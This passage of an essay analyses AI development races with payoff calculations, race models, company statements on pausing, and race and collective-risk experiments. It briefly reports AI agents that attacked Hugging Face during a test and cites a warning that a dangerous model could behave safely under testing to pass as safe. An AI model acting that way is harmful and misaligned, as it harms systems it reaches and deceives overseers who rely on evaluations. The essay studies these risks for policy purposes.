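The catastrophe term, p × D, appears on both sides and cancels out. The remaining inequality holds whenever W is greater than L and p is below 100%. Even a developer who thought catastrophe 90% likely should join, because staying out would not save their life, and joining would give them an even chance of winning in the other 10% of cases.

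On these assumptions, the excuse is sound. It also makes a developer's beliefs even harder to infer from their conduct, because they would build whether they put the risk at 5% or 90%. The exception is a developer who is certain of catastrophe. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, calls that case the "suicide race", in which any launch kills everyone and building a second system only adds its cost to the loss.

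However, the argument assumes that joining does not make catastrophe more likely. That is doubtful, since two developers in a close race have less time for safety work than one with a clear lead. Let W, L and D be 1, −1 and −9 as before, and suppose that the rival alone would run a 20% risk. If you stay out, your expected payoff is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−9) = −2.6.

If you join and the risk becomes q, winning and losing are equally likely and cancel out, so only the catastrophe counts:

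(1 − q) × 0 + q × (−9) = −9q.

Joining the race has a higher expected value than staying out (−2.6) only if q, the probability of catastrophe after joining, is below 28.9%. Joining is therefore worthwhile if it raises the probability of catastrophe by less than about 9 percentage points. If catastrophe were ninety-nine times as bad as winning is good, that limit would be only 0.8 points.

For a developer who mainly wants a longer life, the margin may be smaller still, because a rival's superintelligence, if safe, would presumably cure the loser's diseases too. Suppose that losing to a safe rival is worth 0.9, against 1 for winning. Staying out is worth 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 9, or −1.08, and joining is better only if it adds less than about 0.4 percentage points to the risk. The hope of a cure for ageing gives a selfish person a reason to want superintelligence built, but hardly any reason to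 insist on building it themselves. A developer who accepts much extra danger to come first must want something else from winning, such as money, fame or power, or must be afraid of what a winning rival would do.

Developers may also believe that they are more careful than their rivals. If their system would carry a 10% risk and the rival's 20%, a race that either is equally likely to win carries a 15% risk, so joining makes everyone safer. But if the rival responds to the competition by skipping tests, and its risk rises to 30%, the average returns to 20% and joining no longer reduces the risk. In a 2023 essay for TIME, Grace compares the developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint, reasoning that Bob might sprint too and would do it worse. Everyone in the crowd can reason this way, but they can't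 all be the most careful.

A developer may do best to go slowly while its rival goes fast if its safety work also helps the rival. Grace describes a case in which the rival puts everything into speed, and a developer who put everything into safety would have no chance of coming first. Unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and half of the developer's safety work carries over to the rival. Although the rival is also more likely to misuse a victory, the developer does best to put everything into safety, because making the probable winner half safe is worth more than an even chance of winning with unsafe AI. Grace warns that the model is crude and that other plausible numbers favour racing. The argument would also fail if the rival ignored the research, as one of her friends objected.

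### What competition does to safety

The danger a race adds depends on how many precautions the competitors give up to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for any number of teams. Each team has a randomly drawn skill at building AI and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the project has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everybody.

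To a team, a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Teams cannot drop out or agree to slow down together.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. Let n be the number of teams and μ the highest possible skill. If all teams choose the same safety level s, and one team lowers its own by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so this is how much it gains from each extra chance of winning. On the other hand, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs a greater risk. The gain and the loss balance when

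s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if that number is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore both lower safety. A wider spread of skill raises it, since corner-cutting then does less to decide the winner.

The next table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. At that value, the most skilled team leads the least skilled by as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

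| | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Every team knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own skill nor anyone else's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking less care. When everyone's skill is public, the leader can see how close the next team is and takes only as much care as it can without being overtaken, which is very little if the two are nearly level.

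However, extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks. Later work also qualifies the finding that information is harmful. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find that states that learn about each other's capabilities may compete less if they discover they are far apart, or more if they discover they are close.

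The percentages come from an abstract model and are not forecasts. But they give reason to doubt that fear of death will keep developers careful. The teams in the model know they would lose everything in a disaster, yet they accept a large chance of one if they dislike losing the race enough. With no enmity, they would choose full safety, even though they would still like to succeed.

A race can therefore make it sensible to skip a precaution that a lone developer would take, but only if the precaution takes enough time. Suppose, with the earlier payoffs of 1, −1 and −9, that both systems carry a 20% risk and a test would lower your chance of winning from 50% to 49%. That percentage point is worth 0.016 to you, because winning leaves you 1.6 better off than losing. Each percentage point the test takes off your own system's risk is worth about 0.05, so the test is worth running if it cuts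 that risk by more than about a third of a point. A developer who skips a test that is quicker or more effective than this break-even one is reckless even by the standards of the race, and competition is no excuse for skipping precautions that take no time.

### People who race and games that reward it

All these calculations concern what is in a developer's interest. Companies are rushing and say that they must, but this does not show that rushing serves them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their playing chess does not make the event a chess tournament, and any of them who came to win a prize has chosen a bad strategy.

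Grace's main image is of several cities dragging wooden horses through their own gates, each determined to get one inside before its enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing other cities pull theirs in is a poor reason for a city to install the biggest one in its own square. Grace thinks it matters whether racing really is the best selfish strategy, because people use talk of a race to justify imposing great risks on others and giving up on coordination. Both justifications require that it is, and the racers' behaviour can't establish that.

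The Trojan horse image is slightly unfair to the racers, since a horse full of soldiers would ruin only the city that took it in. If a rival's superintelligence could kill everyone, holding back does not protect a developer, so building can remain the best reply to a rival who builds. Her point is strongest against developers who think the danger is high and would raise it a good deal by joining the race. It also gives sceptics another explanation to rule out, which is that a developer may be sincere about the danger but have misjudged the game.

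### Fear of the wrong winner

Some people reply that losing would be far worse than these examples assume. Grace reports that when she tells friends there is no point in racing if everyone dies, they answer that humanity might survive, and that the whole future would then depend on who had won. They say the other side might have worse values, or might permanently impose some foolish version of them. Grace doubts that foreign values are much worse than local ones, and thinks almost any people with vast intelligence at their disposal would have a similar chance of creating a good world.

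If the friends are right and L is −5 instead of −1, with the other numbers as before, joining the race is the better choice even if it raises the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 54%. If L is −9, defeat is as bad as death, and joining is better however much danger it adds, short of certain catastrophe, because staying out guarantees the worst outcome whether or not the rival's machine works. Precautions are also harder to justify, since a test that lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point must now cut the risk of one's own system by about 1.6 points instead of a third of a point.

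But the fear of losing does not justify turning down a joint stop. As Papenhausen observes, L does not appear in the crossover formula, because nobody loses the race if both sides hold back. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, someone who fears a Chinese victory as much as death should still prefer mutual restraint to building alone once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 10%. They would need stronger evidence that China had stopped, though. At a 20% risk, they should hold back only if they are at least 80% sure that it has, compared with 44% for someone who thinks losing is only as bad as winning is good.

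The harm from losing the race also depends on who wins. An American executive may reasonably fear living under an authoritarian state with a superintelligence. But the executive is also racing other American companies, and if one of those won, the executive would probably lose money and standing rather than freedom or life. Grace writes in TIME that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care very much. And if one American company paused alone, the others could still compete with China. So the fear of China is a better reason for a government to keep its companies working than for any one company to hurry.

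Even a hostile winner might not be able to dominate everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that AI companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing their models. Rivals can also copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers (distillation). A state that expected defeat might sabotage the leader or attack its data centres. All this makes a decisive lead harder to get, which reduces both the value of coming first and the harm of coming second. The danger of sabotage and war is a further reason not to start such a race.

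### Are the rivals bound to build it?

The excuse is strongest when the rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether one should race against such a rival, because they don't think such rivals exist. They start from the usual prisoner's dilemma, in which a side gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other side races. Once they account for the danger of a race and for doubts about whether the winner could dominate, the payoff for racing alone falls to 3 and the payoff for a joint race falls to 1. Only the order of these numbers matters. Racing alone is now no better than joint restraint, so a side has a reason to race only if it expects the other to race.

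That expectation can be self-fulfilling. If one side speeds up, it gives the other evidence that restraint is hopeless, and both may end up in a race that neither wanted. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If they are right, America can still influence the plans of the rival that Americans most often cite when they make this excuse. Outsiders know little about Beijing's intentions, though, and would struggle to tell a secret programme from restraint.

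A leading developer also speeds up its rivals more directly, because they can try to steal or distil whatever it builds, and catching up is easier than advancing the frontier. A company that races to stay ahead of a less careful rival may therefore help that rival reach the same dangerous system sooner. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players also adjusted their choices to what their opponent had just done.

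*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), assumes that exactly one of two countries is guaranteed to develop AGI. Each country chooses between its normal pace and a faster one that gives safety a lower priority. The report finds that both are more likely to speed up when the advantage of coming first exceeds the perceived risk, and that cooperation becomes more stable when the risk is greater. So even if someone is certain to build AGI, a reckless pace isn't inevitable, and that certainty doesn't by itself explain why a developer skipped a safeguard.

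Suppose a rival will certainly build if you do, but might stop for good if you stop first. With a 20% risk of death and payoffs of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and −9 for dying, a joint race has an expected value of −1.8, and staying out while the rival builds has an expected value of −2.6. Stopping is then the better gamble if it has at least a 31% chance of making the rival stop. For someone who thinks defeat is as bad as death, that chance must be at least 44%.

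The head of a leading company may have that much influence over one rival, especially if they publicly offer to stop if others do, which is much less risky than stopping alone. But they have several rivals, and one refusal may be enough to keep the race going. If five companies each had an 80% chance of following, independently of one another, the chance that all five would follow would be only 33%. Their decisions would probably not be independent, since each company that stopped would make it easier for the next to stop.

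## Staying at the frontier to keep options open

A developer who thinks the race is dangerous may stay in it because a leading position could give it useful options later. It could study dangerous models directly, set standards that rivals copy, advise governments, or stop at a decisive moment and persuade others to stop too. A developer who defends staying this way promises to use its position well, which goes beyond claiming that leaving would do no good because a rival would build superintelligence anyway.

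### What the companies hoped to gain

According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a major reason for the company's existence is that safety research needs frontier models. The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, some safety methods work only on large models, and proving that large models are dangerous would require having one to study. If safety turned out to be unsolvable, Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world could prevent dangerous AI. The company added that it had shown some restraint with Claude, its main model. It trained the first version in the spring of 2022, but used it for safety research and released it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

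OpenAI set out a similar plan the same year in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, but put more weight on releasing models and learning from their use. It said it would operate "as if these risks are existential" and would change its plans significantly if the dangers of release came to outweigh the benefits. It also expected that developers might have to slow down together at "critical junctures".

Both companies still defend themselves in this way. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic makes careful practices attractive and competitors copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and says that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in that practice. He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built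 safely. OpenAI published its own essay on the same day in November 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI concluded that it would choose to go without superintelligence if the only way to get it was for people to lose control of their future.

This influence has worked better on rivals than on governments. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, as part of a wider plan to slow down. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and that Musk and Hassabis supported the plan. But Trump refused to slow down, and Beijing dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook".

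A company may not need to lead to have this influence. Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works to some extent for a company that is behind, and the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a reason not to race for first place. People can also gain influence by resigning, as Coxon did, though he could do this only once.

The argument from research has a different weakness, because the most informative model to study is always the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because examining the models of that time for signs of dangerous goals was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In 2029, someone could dismiss the models of 2026 in the same way. But Amodei thinks that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, that the time to slow down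 has come, and that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

### What an open choice is worth

In investment theory, option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a company can open a mine for $100 million. In a year it will know whether the ore is worth $180 million or $60 million, which it considers equally likely. If it opens the mine now, it makes $20 million on average. If it waits and opens the mine only when the ore proves valuable, it makes $80 million half the time and nothing otherwise, or $40 million on average. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth $20 million.

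Now suppose the company will lose its lease unless it pays a fee. Giving up the lease would also close off a choice, because the company could never open the mine. It should pay up to $20 million to keep the lease and wait. But a company that would open the mine whatever it learned about the ore should pay nothing to wait, since it has no use for the information.

Launching a superintelligence and leaving the race are both hard to reverse. A mistaken launch could kill everyone, and a company that lets its researchers go and sells its chips cannot easily return to the front. The value of keeping options open therefore gives a developer reason to delay the launch and to stay in the race. But staying makes the race more dangerous in the meantime, and a developer who would carry on whatever it learned gains nothing from keeping its options open.

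Some options are much easier to keep. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support work on ways to deliberately slow development across the whole frontier. In their letter, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they argued that society may need "the option to buy time". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so a company could support their request without giving up its place at the frontier.

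### One safe release after another

A developer can fear superintelligence and still release today's model without contradicting itself. Suppose it thinks this year's model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, next year's one in ten thousand, and the one after that one in ten. It can judge the first two safe enough to release, earn money and learn from them, and still refuse to release the third.

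OpenAI had further reasons for releasing models step by step. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* explains that people can prepare better for dangerous AI, unemployment and misinformation if change comes gradually and they have real systems to think about. *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* quotes OpenAI as saying that many of its staff thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon but develop slowly from there. If AGI came later, developers might have accumulated a lot of computing power by then, which could make progress dangerously sudden. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* remarks that learning from today's systems also suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. A company that cared only about sales would release much the same models, though that doesn't make the strategy wrong.

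The step-by-step argument treats each release as a separate decision, but each one affects the next. A release may fund the next model, win customers who would suffer from a halt, and push rivals to hurry. The developer then reaches the dangerous model with less freedom to refuse it than it had when it made the plan.

A developer may also fail to recognise the dangerous model. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful AI exists, because a dangerous model that behaves safely during tests would get the same results as a safe one. It thought telling the two apart would be nearly impossible by most methods, and "merely very difficult" for researchers who could read a model's internal workings. Anthropic concluded that it should act as if it might be in one of the worst scenarios until it had enough evidence that it was not. A developer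 that follows this rule cannot treat a run of harmless releases as proof that the next one will be harmless.

### What a developer can take back

A developer that releases a model keeps the option to stop only if it can undo the release. Most frontier models run on their developer's own computers, and customers reach them over the internet, so the developer can switch them off. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were then unavailable to everyone for several weeks. Developers can therefore withdraw a hosted model, although Anthropic did so under government pressure. Withdrawing a model doesn't undo what users have already done with it or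 what rivals have already distilled from it.

A developer cannot take back a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it and pass it on. Theft has the same effect, even if the company never meant to publish the model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated groups of computers to make theft harder.

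A developer also cannot undo its effect on rivals. Once it has shown that something is possible, they know it too and can raise money to catch up, even if the developer later withdraws its model. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". This acceleration is probably the main drawback of staying at the frontier.

Some danger also comes before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, so a developer who plans to stop just before releasing a dangerous system may stop too late. It is safer to stop before training the system or using it inside the company.

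### When staying in the race pays

Suppose that by staying in the race a firm adds 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance of a moment when it could cut the risk by 10 points, perhaps by revealing that a new model is uncontrollable and persuading governments to halt everyone. If a is the probability that the firm would act at that moment, staying lowers the overall risk only if

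0.3 × a × 10 > 1,

which means that a must be above one third. A firm that is 90% likely to act reduces the risk by 1.7 points on balance. A firm that is 20% likely to act increases it by 0.4 points, even if everyone who works there sincerely believes that they are making the world safer.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the firm added 1 point of risk every year and had to wait three years for the same 30% chance, staying would not reduce the risk even if it were certain to act. A firm in second place might do better. If it added only 0.4 points of risk and could still remove 6 points, it would need only a 22% chance of acting.

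A selfish founder also counts the rewards of staying. A founder who would accept an extra half a percentage point of risk of death for the money and status would stay if the firm had more than a one-in-six chance of acting. So a founder may truthfully say that they stay to be able to stop, and still stay when the chance of stopping is too low to make anyone safer.

To act at the right moment, the firm has to notice it, want to act and have the legal power to do so. If each condition independently had a 70% chance of being met, the firm would have a 34% chance of acting, which is barely enough. At 60% each, the chance would be only 22%.

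The firm is more likely to notice the moment if it has decided beforehand what to look for. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree not to pass a common limit on capability until they can monitor their models better. One measure he suggests, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a log perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know which ones. The measure also misses improvements developers make after the main stage of training, and is hard to compare between companies. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI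 has not said where the first limit should lie, who would check it or what would happen if a company broke it.

Amodei's promise to stop depends on a change in his own beliefs. Thezvi objects that Amodei never explains why he would notice if safe development became impossible, or why he would then stop. The objection seems fair, since a person who has built a company on the belief that safe AI is possible has many reasons to keep believing it. If Amodei committed in advance to stop at a specific test result, it would be harder for him to persuade himself to continue.

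Even a willing chief executive needs the legal power to stop. In 2023 OpenAI said that its governing non-profit could override commercial interests, and that it had capped investors' returns to avoid being tempted to release something catastrophic. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. These arrangements help a company stop on its own, but stopping together with rivals raises another difficulty. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, may deter AI companies from cooperating on safety. That could affect schemes like the one Alaga and Schuett propose in *Coordinated pausing*, in which developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities.

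The firm also needs a lead large enough to give it time for safety work. If it is two months ahead and the work takes a year, a rival will overtake it long before it has finished. If the firm in the example could have removed only 3 points of risk instead of 10, staying would have increased the risk, however determined the firm was to act. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait before it uses new frontier models to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests that Anthropic thinks it can give up only a small part of its lead if it acts alone.

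In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. But OpenAI would presumably judge for itself which projects qualify, so it could avoid the obligation by finding fault with the leading project.

### Why the option gets harder to use

A company that plans to stop later will have to stop when it has more to lose. Anthropic could hold Claude back in 2022 without disappointing any customers. UA.News reports that Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, the most of any listing in history. By then a long halt could hurt investors, customers and any employees who held shares. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%, so politicians may also resist a halt.

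Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, objects that the company's 2023 text never discusses the strong incentives its founders, funders and employees would have to speed up. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models, but that it later released models it described as advancing the frontier. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow, and argues that the industry should not police itself even if his concern is genuine. Amodei does not deny this pressure, and Quartz notes that he has called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap".

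Suppose a company is 80% likely to act if the decisive moment comes this year, and its growing commitments reduce that likelihood by a fifth each year. After four years, the likelihood will be about 33%, just below the one-third threshold. By then, the company's presence in the race makes everyone less safe, including its leaders, even if they are as frightened as ever.

One reply is that a rich company can afford to stop for longer, and that people will accept a halt more readily as the danger becomes more obvious. This reply has some merit, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes one company that paused some of its training under commercial pressure. But short pauses cost much less than giving up a profitable line of research for years.

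A better answer is for companies to bind themselves while they are still willing. Amodei proposes a law under which public agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their training or release. He calls legislation the only way to ensure widespread compliance. Under such a law, stopping would no longer depend on whether a chief executive could justify it to shareholders, and a company that stopped would have less reason to fear that its American rivals would carry on. Grace gives many examples of valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics. American regulators, for instance, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Restraint is evidently possible even when the benefits are large, but in the vaccine case the decision was made by regulators, not by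 the firms that stood to profit.

A binding law would close off some choices too. Lawmakers might set a threshold that stops harmless models, or one that lets a dangerous model through because nobody thought to test for the danger it poses. They could reduce this problem by letting a regulator revise the thresholds, provided companies could not pressure it into raising them whenever a model came close to one.

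## Laboratory experiments on racing under personal risk

Game theory can be used to work out what a self-interested competitor should do, but real people may be more or less careful than that. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han (2026) paid volunteers to race each other. Their experiment is an unusually good test of the personal-risk argument because they varied how much each player stood to lose and kept the competition the same. If fear of personal loss makes people careful, players with more to lose should have taken fewer risks.

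### How the race worked

Each player played a technology company racing one anonymous opponent. In each round, both simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

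Players also earned a small number of points in each round. They got 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6.

Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. This chance grew with the share of rounds in which they played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Someone who chose Unsafe half the time under the 60% maximum would face a 30% risk. But only players who won or tied faced the setback, so losers kept their small earnings however often they had chosen Unsafe.

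The table shows a player's average payoff in points if both players make the same choice in every round.

| | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| You play Unsafe, rival plays Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both play Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| You play Safe, rival plays Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under the 10% cap, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. Under the higher caps, the choice between these two plans is a stag hunt.

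Plans that mix Safe and Unsafe moves can do better still. Under the 90% cap, a player who makes one Unsafe move against a rival who always plays Safe wins by half a step and runs only a 10% risk over nine rounds. A player whose rival always plays Unsafe can play Safe once and Unsafe from then on, finishing half a step behind with about 17 points and never facing the setback. So an Unsafe move is not always reckless, even when the cap is high.

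### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their main analysis covers 338 of them. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test of whether they understood the rules. The researchers preregistered two predictions, recording them publicly before collecting the data so that they could not adjust them to fit the results. They predicted that people would play Safe more often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and that people's attitudes to risk would affect how often they played Unsafe.

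The data supported neither. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time under the 60% cap and 56.4% of the time under the 90% cap. The experiment could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but probably not a difference of ten. Beforehand, the researchers measured attitudes to risk by asking each player to pick one of six coin-toss gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. The choice of gamble did not predict how people raced.

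After seeing these results, the researchers added the group with the 10% cap, which played Unsafe 64% of the time. So people may take more risks when the danger to themselves is small, but this evidence is weaker. The difference only just passed the usual test of statistical significance, and disappeared when the researchers allowed for other influences on play. They also collected the data for the three caps in different months, and the groups differed in other ways, such as the share of South Africans (69% under the 10% cap and 23% under the 60% cap).

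The remaining findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after their predictions had failed. The clearest is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high, enough to turn an even chance into a 70% chance. The effect is smaller in a second model, which allows for some pairs being more inclined to play Unsafe throughout. Players who opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

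The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind leads people to play Unsafe, is less robust. It holds when both players have just played Safe, and it is significant only if the analysis also includes the player's first move. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe, but not significantly. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that players feared being left behind. Another possible explanation is that trailing players could choose Unsafe out of prudence, because under the rules it pays more and carries no danger for someone who stays behind.

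### What this means for the personal-risk argument

The results count against the reassuring form of the argument. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made the worst case much worse for anyone who won, yet people took about as many risks as before. The researchers built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. If players in the model respond strongly to what each strategy earns, Unsafe play almost vanishes when the maximum risk is 90%. To fit what people did in the experiment, the researchers had to assume that payoffs influenced players only weakly.

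The results also weaken the sceptical argument. Players in the 90% group knew about the risks they took, since they had passed a test on the rules and their screens displayed their accumulated risk in every round. Some of those risks were sensible replies to a rival who was also taking risks. Yet someone who saw only these players' moves might conclude that they thought the danger was slight.

However, the experiment does not show that competition caused the risk-taking. Every player had a rival, so nobody knows how often people playing alone would have chosen Unsafe for the same extra points and speed.

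### When a whole group can lose

A superintelligence that escaped control would ruin more than the company that built it. Economists and biologists have studied such shared dangers for almost two decades, usually with climate change in mind. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues asked whether a group would reach a common target if missing it would hurt every member.

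The experimenters put people in groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, everyone could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, an average of €20 each, people kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost what they had left with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the group.

When the risk was 10%, a selfish group did better to pay nothing, because each member would keep €36 on average, compared with €20 if the group reached the target. At 50%, the two amounts were equal. At 90%, members of a group that paid nothing would keep only €4 each on average, a fifth of what they would keep by reaching the target. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which describes a later experiment that reran the 90% condition, reports that only about half of the original groups reached the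 target at that risk, even though every member was better off if their group did.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that letting players communicate led to much better results, but only when everyone knew the threshold for danger. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

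In some groups, the loss was uncertain (between €10 and €20). In others, the threshold was uncertain (between 100 and 200 chips), and a spinning wheel determined it after the students had paid. Some groups faced both uncertainties.

| What the group knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average number of chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Threshold only | 10 of 10 | 156 |
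| Loss only | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 80 |

When the threshold was known, no student could safely break their pledge. If the other nine each bought their 15 chips, a student who bought none would save €6 but lose €15. The two groups that failed did so because one member in each bought far fewer chips than pledged.

When the threshold was uncertain, each extra chip between 100 and 200 lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That was worth €0.15 to the buyer, and the chip itself returned another €0.05, but it cost €1. The same chip was worth €2 to the group as a whole. So a student who badly wanted to avoid the loss and understood the odds perfectly still had a selfish reason not to pay. The uncertainty turned the game from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, although the danger was just as great.

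Groups with an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets than the others, about 167 chips on average, but bought fewer than half that number. Roughly four in five of their members contributed less than they had pledged, compared with 2% of students who knew the threshold. Many said afterwards that they had made their proposals to encourage others to pay. Their answers to a questionnaire suggest that they understood the risk well, even though a critic might have concluded from their contributions that they didn't believe in the loss. AI executives who call for restraint and then continue development could likewise believe their own warnings.

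Later experiments support the main result. Barrett and Dannenberg found in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* that groups cope with a little uncertainty about the threshold but fail when there is a lot. With the payoffs from their 2012 game, a selfish player should keep contributing only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than about 16 chips. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that uncertainty did the most harm when players did not know how likely each threshold was. Still, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) notes that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold.

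AI developers are closer to the groups that failed. Nobody knows how capable a system must be before people lose control of it, or can reliably calculate the odds. LeCun, who says people won't build AI if it is dangerous, seems to assume that they will recognise the danger in time. Developers could agree on a limit, as Pachocki has proposed, but going slightly past it would not automatically cause a catastrophe, so it would deter companies less than a known natural threshold would. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend agreements with built-in penalties, such as trade restrictions on countries that refuse to join.

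### Private setbacks and shared ones

A setback in the AI race experiment affected only the player who suffered it. A player who always chose Safe therefore faced no risk, whereas people at a careful AI company could still die from a rival's mistake. A player could also escape the danger by losing, but losing a real race would not protect anyone from extinction. Caution was thus a better defence in the experiment than it would be in a real race, yet people still played Unsafe more than half the time.

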